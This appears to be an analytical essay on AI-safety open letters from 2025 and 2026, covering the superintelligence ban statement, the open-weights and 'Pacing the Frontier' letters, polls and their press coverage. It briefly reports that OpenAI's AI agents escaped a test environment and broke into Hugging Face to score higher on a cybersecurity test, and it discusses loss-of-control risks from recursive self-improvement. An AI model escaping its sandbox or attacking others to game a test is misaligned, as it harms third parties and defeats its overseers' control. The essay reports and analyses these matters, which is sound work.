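The institute called the statement and an accompanying poll signs of a "growing global consensus". The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. An obvious objection is that Prince Harry and other signatories, such as a singer and an admiral, know no more than most people about whether engineers could control a superintelligence.

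On the first condition, the objection is right. Only the signatures of people who study AI are evidence about whether it can be made safe. Of the "five Nobel laureates" in the press release, only Hinton is an AI scientist. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists, Daron Acemoğlu is an economist and Beatrice Fihn campaigned against nuclear weapons. However, the signatories did not need to show that scientists agree with them, only that there is no broad consensus that superintelligence will be safe. The signatures of Bengio, Hinton and Russell are enough to establish that, since a consensus without them would not be very broad.

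The second condition concerns what the public wants, and a duke's opinion on that counts no more or less than anyone else's. Famous people are a poor sample of the public, but the list does show that people from different parties, professions and religions share the worry. That is useful to know in Washington, where politicians might otherwise dismiss it as the other side's cause. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote in support that the discussion should not be "cast as a struggle between so called doomers and optimists".

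The signatories also objected to superintelligence for quite different reasons. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make fortunes from advertising. O'Brien quoted this but left out the next sentence, in which Gordon-Levitt said that this was what big companies meant by superintelligence. The preamble uses the word differently. A chatbot that hooks children could be far less capable than a human being, and the prohibition would not cover it. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, so proof that they were safe would presumably not satisfy him.

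### How reporters told it

The famous signatories brought the statement news coverage, some of it good. O'Brien's report quoted all 30 words, including both conditions. But *Fortune* ran it under a headline about a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world", and the first sentence referred to superintelligence "that threatens humanity", as though this were settled. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, an edited version of the same report, was more accurate because it attributed the claim to the signatories, who "say [it] could threaten humanity", and included "for now" in the headline.

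*Fortune* also published its own article that morning. In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, Nolan (2025) named Hinton, Bengio and Russell first and Harry and Meghan later, but the headline reversed the order.

Editors gave one Agence France-Presse (AFP) report different headlines. Much the same text appeared as SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, while The Jakarta Post (2025) put AI experts and politicians in its headline. The report's first sentence said the signatories demanded "an end to the development" of AI that can outsmart humans, and mentioned no conditions. Its second sentence gave conditions and attributed them to the open letter, but took the wording from the press release. The letter requires scientists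 to agree that superintelligence will be safe, whereas the release requires only that the technology be "reliably safe and controllable", without specifying who would decide.

Other reporters also described the demand imprecisely, though in smaller ways. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened by describing a ban until companies could deploy the technology safely, although the signatories objected to developing it at all. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which might cover much ordinary AI research. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* did better. It named no celebrity in its headline and gave both conditions in its first sentence.

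Two other publications covered more than who had signed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasted the statement with the White House's position and disclosed that the institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond*, written for public relations professionals, discussed what the companies should do next.

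| Report | First people named in the text | Conditions | Response from companies or officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien | Harry and Meghan | Both, in full | None, but Tegmark says he wrote to chief executives |
| Nolan | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Both | None |
| Transformer | Harry and Meghan | Both, in full | Earlier remarks by two White House officials |
| PR Daily | Wozniak and Bannon | Proof of safety, with a public say mentioned separately | None, but companies are advised to answer |

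None of these four reports includes a company's response to the statement. Without an opposing side to quote, the reporters mostly wrote about the unlikely mix of people who had signed it. PR Daily warned that companies that did not respond might look "evasive or reckless", because the question had shifted from whether to regulate AI to what companies were doing to make it safe.

### The case against the prohibition

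The White House was unsympathetic. According to Transformer, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI. After the statement appeared, Mowshowitz reported, senior White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan had argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) that winning the AI race came down to market share. His label was inaccurate, since the institute had praised AI tools in the statement's preamble. He had also said that he did not expect even human-level AI soon, and if he was right, a prohibition on superintelligence would stop very little.

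Krishnan was endorsing a more careful critic, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball set out his objections in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Liron Shapira hosted in November 2025. He argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition legislators could agree on would probably cover useful systems as well. As an example, he imagined a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science and beats every human lawyer and programmer. He thought such a system could exist by about 2030 without threatening anybody's survival. He also argued that researchers can't establish whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and studying them in a confined setting. Under a ban, only an approved group, possibly a cartel of governments, could do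 that work, and it would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball thought that monopoly would be dangerous too, and he doubted that countries would cooperate on a ban.

Tegmark answered that no definition was necessary. Drug regulators don't have a special rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without limbs, as thalidomide did. They require a drug's maker to measure its benefits and harms, and independent experts decide whether to approve it. An AI regulator could do the same, and would not let a company sell a system unless the company could show that it would stay under control.

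This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but as Ball immediately pointed out, it describes a licensing system. It covers only the first of the statement's conditions, since regulators approve drugs without polling the public. Nor does it answer Ball's point about research, because a drug company can test a new medicine on a few volunteers, while a superintelligence might be dangerous in the laboratory. Ball also worried that the many established businesses and workers threatened by AI would press a regulator with such wide powers to block models that eliminate jobs, whether or not the models were unsafe.

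Ball would normally rely on liability, so that a company pays for the harm its product does. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball also conceded that liability fails in that case and that extreme risks can justify rules made in advance, though he did not think anyone had shown convincingly how extinction would happen.

Much of the other argument was about whether people should sign a demand before they know how to carry it out. Tegmark argued that campaigners were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued that a vague statement lets people discover how many others care, after which they can work out a plan. Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. He also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence, because he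 objected to the idea of waiting for proof of safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, who supposed that the drafters had added the condition to please people like Ball.

### What the poll measured

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a poll that the institute released with the statement. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and answered questions about the benefits and risks of both. Seventy-three percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and 12 percent opposed strong regulation.

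The most widely quoted figure, 64 percent, combined two groups that Transformer reported separately. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent would allow it once it was safe and controllable. Nolan reported that all 64 percent wanted to wait for proof of safety. That understates the opposition, because nearly half of them would not accept superhuman AI even then. If the poll is right, almost a third of Americans would still oppose it after a complete scientific consensus, and the rest might not amount to "strong public buy-in".

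Tegmark overstated the opposition when he claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent of respondents wanted developers to go "as quickly as possible", and he counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. A majority, 64 percent, chose one of the two restrictive answers, but about 31 percent chose none of these three answers. He used the 95 percent figure again in the debate with Ball.

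### Unions, churches and families

The institute's next text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), made many more demands. An alliance of political, religious and labour groups had drafted it in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, and the institute announced it on 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles under five headings. One repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence but lowers the bar for lifting it, requiring scientists to agree only that superintelligence "can be done safely". Others call for off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, an end to AI monopolies and no legal personhood for AI systems. Companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users before release, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children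 would face criminal penalties.

The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, along with Bengio and Russell. The extinction statement had won broad support by being cut to one sentence, while this text did so by including something for everyone: "shared prosperity" for the unions, family bonds and religious liberty for the churches, and protection from manipulative chatbots for parents. It is therefore hard to tell from an endorsement which principles a group cares about. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, had a note printed beside its name saying that the parts on liability and competition needed more work. It would have helped if the doubtful signatories of 2023 had done the same. The list of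 organisations also needs some pruning, since it contains a travel website, a network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence and several names that appear twice.

The Future of Life Institute published another survey, *New Poll* (2026), with the declaration. It covered 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Sixty-nine percent agreed with the principle on superintelligence and 9 percent disagreed. The headline result, 80 percent to 10 for keeping humans in charge, is weaker evidence because respondents had to choose between two broad descriptions. In the first, people stay in charge, children are protected, privacy rights are strong and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI moves fast, government avoids heavy rules and markets decide what works, so someone who wanted both rapid progress and protection for children had no suitable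 answer.

The declaration has all four parts of Entman's frame: a problem (machines will replace people as workers, carers and companions), a cause (the companies), a moral judgment (their conduct is reckless) and a remedy (the principles). The word "extinction", which was in the preamble to the October statement, does not appear in the declaration's preamble or principles. This omission brings the safety advocates closer to the critics of 2023 who wanted attention to present harms. The declaration also gives the advocates a case that a teacher or a pastor can make from experience, without judging whether a future system would obey its makers.

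In October, Tegmark told O'Brien that until then the dispute had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds". Unions and churches can mobilise members and turn out voters in ways that computer scientists can't. They also make it harder to divide the dispute along party lines, as Dawn's headline *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* suggested. By December, Michigan Public (2025) was describing Bannon as a key opponent of Sacks's policies, in a dispute over whether Washington should override state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm had lobbied to override them, and the resistance came partly from Trump's own movement.

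But the new allies have their own interests. Actors and teachers may lose work to AI, and one of the principles requires "democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in transforming work. Ball had predicted that people would try to use AI regulation to protect their jobs. There is nothing improper about this, since unions exist to protect jobs, but a legislator would need to separate the principles meant to keep AI under control from those meant to protect employment.

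## Two rival letters in July 2026: open weights and pacing the frontier

No head of a frontier lab signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In July 2026, AI companies and their employees published two letters. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs asked the government to help develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Several reporters treated the letters as opposing sides of one dispute, although OpenAI supported both.

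### The letter on open weights

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download and run. It was among the most capable in the world, according to *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying an American model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. On 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

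Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share the company's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 launch signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Also among them were a16z and Y Combinator, which had campaigned against SB 1047, and Mozilla, which had organised the 2023 statement on openness.

The signatories began with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories expected open-weight models to become just as useful. Universities and small firms could build on a model without paying to train one, customers would not depend on a single supplier, and competition would lower prices. The signatories wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers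 more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted targeted legal action against companies that unlawfully copy closed models.

The threatened ban was on Chinese models, but the signatories wrote about American leadership and, as Shepard (2026) pointed out, did not mention China or Moonshot. Lichtenberg thought this was a problem for them because Xi Jinping had praised openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai a week earlier. Huang now sounded closer to Beijing than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models.

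The first reports focused on which companies had not signed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as absent. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* went further, arguing that the three absent companies, which sell closed models, would each gain if Washington blocked Moonshot. But it also reported that Sam Altman was "glad to see" the support for open models, which hardly suggests a break. OpenAI and Google both signed over the weekend, and the next headlines included TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. A company's absence on launch day is weak evidence of its position, since it may have refused, may still be deciding, or may not have heard about the letter in time.

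The list of signatories grew quickly. PPC Land counted 77 organisations in a report from about 28 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave 235 in *Open letters about AI development* on 2 August. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's copy of the letter with a longer list, gave more than 270 on 3 August. By then the signatories included Amazon and SpaceX, as well as Spotify, Uber and DoorDash, which are better known for using software than for training frontier models. These counts of organisations don't show how many people at Google or Spotify agreed with the letter.

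### Amodei's answer

Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused the company of fear-mongering the previous autumn, and others said it was using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

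Amodei's greatest fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thought open weights had little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and hands only to the Chinese army. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would not do what their developers intended. He thought open weights did add to this risk, because it is very hard to put safeguards on a model that other people can alter, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

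Amodei proposed stricter controls on sales of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. He agreed with the open-weights signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition, but not about safety. They had written that openness helps researchers develop safeguards and that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. For example, he thought a capable model might soon help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting a population against it would take years even if everything went well.

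The signatories' main example was cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it before anyone exploits it. Both claims could therefore be right about the cases their authors had in mind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who strongly favours wide access, made much the same distinction in an op-ed published the next day. He wrote that broad access could deal with many cybersecurity problems, but that governments and other institutions should coordinate on biological ones, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

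Neither Huang's signatories nor Amodei wanted the ban that officials were discussing. They disagreed about how open models affect safety, and Amodei wanted compulsory tests, which the open-weights letter does not mention. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, but the disagreement was much smaller than readers might have expected from a headline such as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

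### What the lab employees asked for

On Tuesday 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control the systems. A company whose models do much of its research can build the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the work again. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it happens, people will have less and less time to test each model.

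The signatories then made one request, that the US government "support an international effort" to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down now. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. They left the decision on whether to use the tools for later, and did not say who should make it or on what evidence.

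They did not describe the tools either. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that would apply the same rules to every company at the same time, and a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post in strong support, points to early technical work by MIRI, whose researchers found that someone with enough information about a model's computation can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers. An inspector might use this to check whether a company's chips were doing what the company claimed. Tim Fist, whom Mowshowitz also discusses, suggested starting with better state monitoring and better enforcement of chip export controls.

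The first names on the list were unusually senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, as well as Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders. Dean Ball, who had argued against a ban on superintelligence in November 2025, signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Victoria Krakovna, who had complained about the press coverage of the 2015 letter, signed as a research scientist at Google.

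The totals in news reports vary because people kept signing. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July has 1,134 signatories. The website showed 1,171 on 29 July, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 later that day, and Willison gave 1,324 on 2 August. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the later signatories.

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the names on the website with the number of staff each lab had on LinkedIn. The shares in this table come from his figures, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The Meta count comes from akrolsmir's slightly earlier copy.

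| Company | Open-weights letter | Company's response to the pacing letter | Staff who had signed it by 28 July | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed it | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | Signed after launch | Endorsed it | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google | Signed after launch | No immediate reply to CNN | 199 | 1.9% |
| Meta | Signed at launch | Declined to comment to CNN | 62 | not given |

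The percentages are rough. Google's is the least reliable because Trask divided the number of signatories by about 10,200, roughly the staff of Google DeepMind, but the signatories include people from Google's cloud and hardware businesses. A low percentage also doesn't show that the other employees disagreed, since the totals are from the day of publication.

Lab employees took a greater risk in 2024, when 37 of them publicly contradicted their employers over SB 1047. About three-quarters of the signatories in akrolsmir's copy worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, which both endorsed the pacing letter, so signing was probably less risky for most of them. Still, 267 of the 1,134 withheld their names. The signatures are strong evidence that worry about the speed of AI research is common among senior people at several competing labs, which the companies' endorsements alone would not have shown.

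### How headline writers changed the request

Most of the misleading headlines turned a request for tools to use later into a request for a slowdown now. ABC7 ran a CNN story as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Its first sentence repeated the error, saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but its second quoted the actual request. The heading of OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, was also wrong, though the AI-generated summary below it more accurately described a request to "support mechanisms" for controlling the pace. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* corrected its headline in the line directly below by adding "if necessary".

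The headline of Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) has the same problem with timing. It also puts "decelerate" in quotation marks, although the word does not appear in the statement, and refers to "governments", although the signatories addressed only the American government. The editors' social media headline omitted the false quotation but still said the signatories wanted governments to "slow down the AI race".

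Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* misstates what the signatories requested. They asked for an effort to develop tools and proposed no rule that a company would have to obey. Regulation might follow from the request, since a government could hardly hold every company to the same pace without rules.

Other headlines of about the same length were accurate. The words "a way to" made The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* accurate, and the article explained that the letter was "not a call to stop". Nolan's headline in *Fortune* referred to help with a "slowdown plan", and her first sentence said that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. AInauten News' *OpenAI, Anthropic Staff Share Letter Asking US to Help Pace AI Progress* (2026) kept the signatories' own verb, "pace".

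The verb "pace" probably caused some of the trouble. Few people talk about "pacing" an industry, so editors look for a plainer word, and "slow" is the obvious choice. Some signatories used it too. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on the letter's website that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and reporters quoted this more than most other comments. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Vie McCoy of OpenAI signed the letter but opposed a stop. As with the 2023 pause letter, reporters could accurately quote one signatory's comment but could not treat it as the view of everyone who signed.

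The mistake also affected the argument that followed. People who think lab employees want a slowdown now will naturally ask why they don't just slow down, or why China would do the same. These are fair questions, but they are much harder for the signatories to answer if people think they asked for an immediate slowdown, which they did not. By mid-September, Amodei had published an essay urging AI companies to release powerful tools more slowly, so a headline like that of Gibson (2026), *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, was accurate about him.

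### Concentrated control or loss of control

Huang and Zuckerberg worried mainly that a few institutions would control the most powerful AI. The open-weights signatories wrote that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a small number of them creates "single points of failure". Zuckerberg made this argument in more political terms in his *Wall Street Journal* op-ed of 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). The *Washington Examiner* quotes him as writing that the question was not whether superintelligence would exist but "who will have access to it", and that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. He distrusted any plan that relied on a small group of experts to decide what was best for society.

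Both men also thought their competitors exaggerated the danger. Shortly before the open-weights letter appeared, Huang said in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* that talk of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and that frightening people away from using it was a greater danger. In Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*, Zuckerberg said he was surprised that many AI developers' discussions were "so filled with doom". The blogger Manton Reece (2026) read the op-ed as a veiled criticism of Anthropic and found it ironic, since Meta has gathered so much power on the web.

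Amodei and the signatories of the pacing letter worried more about people losing control altogether. In his post about open weights, Amodei worried mostly that dangerous capabilities would spread to governments and attackers. The pacing letter's signatories worried that capabilities would grow too fast for anyone to manage, including the companies that built them. Capabilities could grow that fast even if no model ever left the lab.

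The break-in at Hugging Face gave each side some support. The attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, which sells closed models, and according to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so the staff used open models that they could run themselves. This is good evidence that defenders need open models. But OpenAI wrote in its disclosure, which Nolan quotes, that it had afterwards deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved. It could not have done that if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

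Both theories could be true. A small group could misuse powerful AI, and AI research could also speed up until nobody controls the results. But the remedies conflict. The open-weights signatories wanted to keep "the frontier plural", but each additional frontier developer is another that must agree to a slowdown and have its training checked. Pacing every frontier developer would require an authority able to monitor them all, which is the kind of central power that worries Zuckerberg. The conflict is smaller for models well behind the frontier, which the pacing letter doesn't cover and which Amodei was happy to leave open.

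### China, bad faith and the moat

Critics of the pacing letter raised China first. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument in September, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The Next Web*'s writer thought the signatories had partly conceded the point by admitting that countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. This was hardly a concession, because that pressure was their reason for asking for an international effort rather than a slowdown by the United States alone.

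It is harder to know whether China would take part and whether anyone could verify compliance. Nolan reports that some experts think a deal could resemble nuclear arms control, in which each country accepts limits and inspects the other. Amodei thought limited cooperation on preventing biological weapons might be possible, because China would benefit too. But he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not overtake the United States, and Chinese officials might see little reason to agree to limits that keep them behind. One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that Washington would agree either, given its reluctance to let international bodies make decisions about an important military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons and had little influence.

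Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signatories of bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." The usual answer is that a lab that stops alone loses its place to a less careful competitor. Geoff Penington of OpenAI added that an agreement among the labs themselves could raise antitrust problems. This answer is strong against a permanent slowdown but weaker against a short one. Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, so a company can evidently stop for a while when it thinks it must. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, whose name is first on the list, wrote that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Sinofsky's objection also applies mainly to people like Amodei who run companies, since a research engineer at Google can't make the company stop.

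Andreessen's 2023 charge that large companies warn of danger to keep out competitors also came back. Huang told *Axios* that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", without naming any. Nothing in the pacing letter would require a start-up to get a licence, and any limit on frontier development would bind the signatories' employers first. Such a limit could still suit those employers, because the leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together. The signatories left out the details that would determine whether the tools protect incumbents.

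The other letter's signatories also had money at stake. Forlini, who wrote that she was "not buying" what either side said about its motives, pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies can run capable models. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones, and its president told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal. *Axios* suggested that a company's source of income can help predict its position on open weights. This holds for Nvidia and Anthropic but not for OpenAI and Google, which signed even though they sell mostly closed models. Forlini suggested that OpenAI might fear government control over which models companies can offer. In June, the government had effectively forced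 two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks.

### Nate Soares and the soft wording

Nate Soares of MIRI had the opposite complaint. In clause-by-clause comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the pacing letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but still far too soft. The letter's first sentence refers to a "dramatically better future" that is "not guaranteed", which Soares thought a strange way to describe a technology that, in his account, some experts give a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation and others more than 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that it could greatly improve people's commutes.

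He also objected to the statement's reasons for buying time. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-ins, while the signatories meant AI that replaces humanity. He thought "security measures" and "oversight" sounded reassuring but would do little against machines rapidly improving themselves. He called "pace" a weasel word and would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control. Still, he was glad the statement existed, especially because it was so clear about automated research.

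Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better and wished the signatories could have used it. But he thought many of them would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop", and that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth it. Soares had read the reference to existing work on monitoring models as an attempt to look in control. Mowshowitz thought the drafters were trying to interest the White House by tying their request to something it was already doing.

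They were arguing about the same choice that the organisers of the 2015 letter and the extinction statement had faced. Softer wording brought in people such as Ball and McCoy, who would not have signed a call to stop, and the letter is valuable as evidence mostly because such a broad range of people signed it. However, readers cannot infer from it how many lab employees share Soares's fears, because the text does not address that question. Despite the soft wording, the signatories still faced headlines about a slowdown.

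### Meta and OpenAI on both sides

*The Next Web*'s article on the pacing letter described "two open letters, one week, opposite instincts" and accused the companies of arguing "the opposite case" only days before. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* also presented the week as a clash between people who wanted to spread powerful AI and people who wanted to contain it, but added that Altman was trying to be on both sides.

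OpenAI is the hardest company to place in either camp, because it signed the open-weights letter over the weekend and endorsed the pacing letter days later. On 28 July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. The next day he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed pacing with the White House and that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the employees' letter. *Axios* adds that he wanted governments rather than any one company to make such decisions. The two positions don't contradict each other, since the first letter is about whether the government should restrict models that people can download, and the second is about whether it should prepare to control the speed at which labs build new ones. A sceptic could still see OpenAI as agreeing with everybody, as it had reasons to stay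 on good terms with the administration, the developers who use its models and its own staff.

At Meta, the split was between the company and some of its senior scientists. Meta signed the open-weights letter at launch, and Zuckerberg published his op-ed on the day that Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter. Zhao wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Meta's vice-president for AI research, Dawn Song, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, also signed the pacing letter. The comments on the pacing website are personal and don't commit Meta to anything, but they show that "Meta's view" in a news story may be its chief executive's view, while its chief scientist has a different worry.

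Other companies also don't fit neatly on one side of the contest. The chief scientist of Thinking Machines is the first signatory of the pacing letter, but the company was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July to promote open models. Anthropic looked isolated on Monday, but on Tuesday more than a thousand people from its own staff and its competitors' were on its side.

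The contest frame fits one part of the week. Huang thought the talk of extinction was nonsense and Amodei did not, and they disagreed about whether open models make the world safer. A reporter could describe that conflict accurately by naming the two men and the claim they disputed. When journalists applied the same frame to the two letters, they missed the more surprising news that competitors who disagreed about open weights had largely agreed to prepare for a slowdown. According to *Axios*, the administration was by then close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models, and all these texts were meant to influence which risks it would cover.

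## The September 2026 resignation of Jacob Coxon and the campaign against its message

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. By the next day the posts had over 100 million views. His resignation drew far more attention than the July letter on pacing AI development had six weeks earlier, though more than 1,100 lab employees had signed the letter. By the following Monday, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress and President Trump had called the danger a hoax.

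### Seven posts on X

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He reported that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. According to Coxon, many people at OpenAI carry on because they had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

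Coxon also wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs to pace their work "more viable", and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by urging other lab researchers to consider speaking up.

Coxon had no other signatories to satisfy, unlike the drafters of an open letter. His posts contain all four parts of a frame as Entman defines it: a danger, a cause (the race between companies), a moral judgement ("a hubristic gamble") and a remedy.

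Coxon's resignation also gave reporters an easier story than any letter had, because it involved one person, one decision and a date. Most reported it fairly. Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that "some working on AI development" believed it could threaten human life. Coxon had attributed that belief to "the people building AI". Her version is milder and probably more accurate, since many AI researchers don't believe it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

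### Why this resignation spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's posts with those of two researchers who had resigned earlier over safety. The latest figure for Coxon comes from Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

| Who resigned | Company | What they wrote | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
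| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
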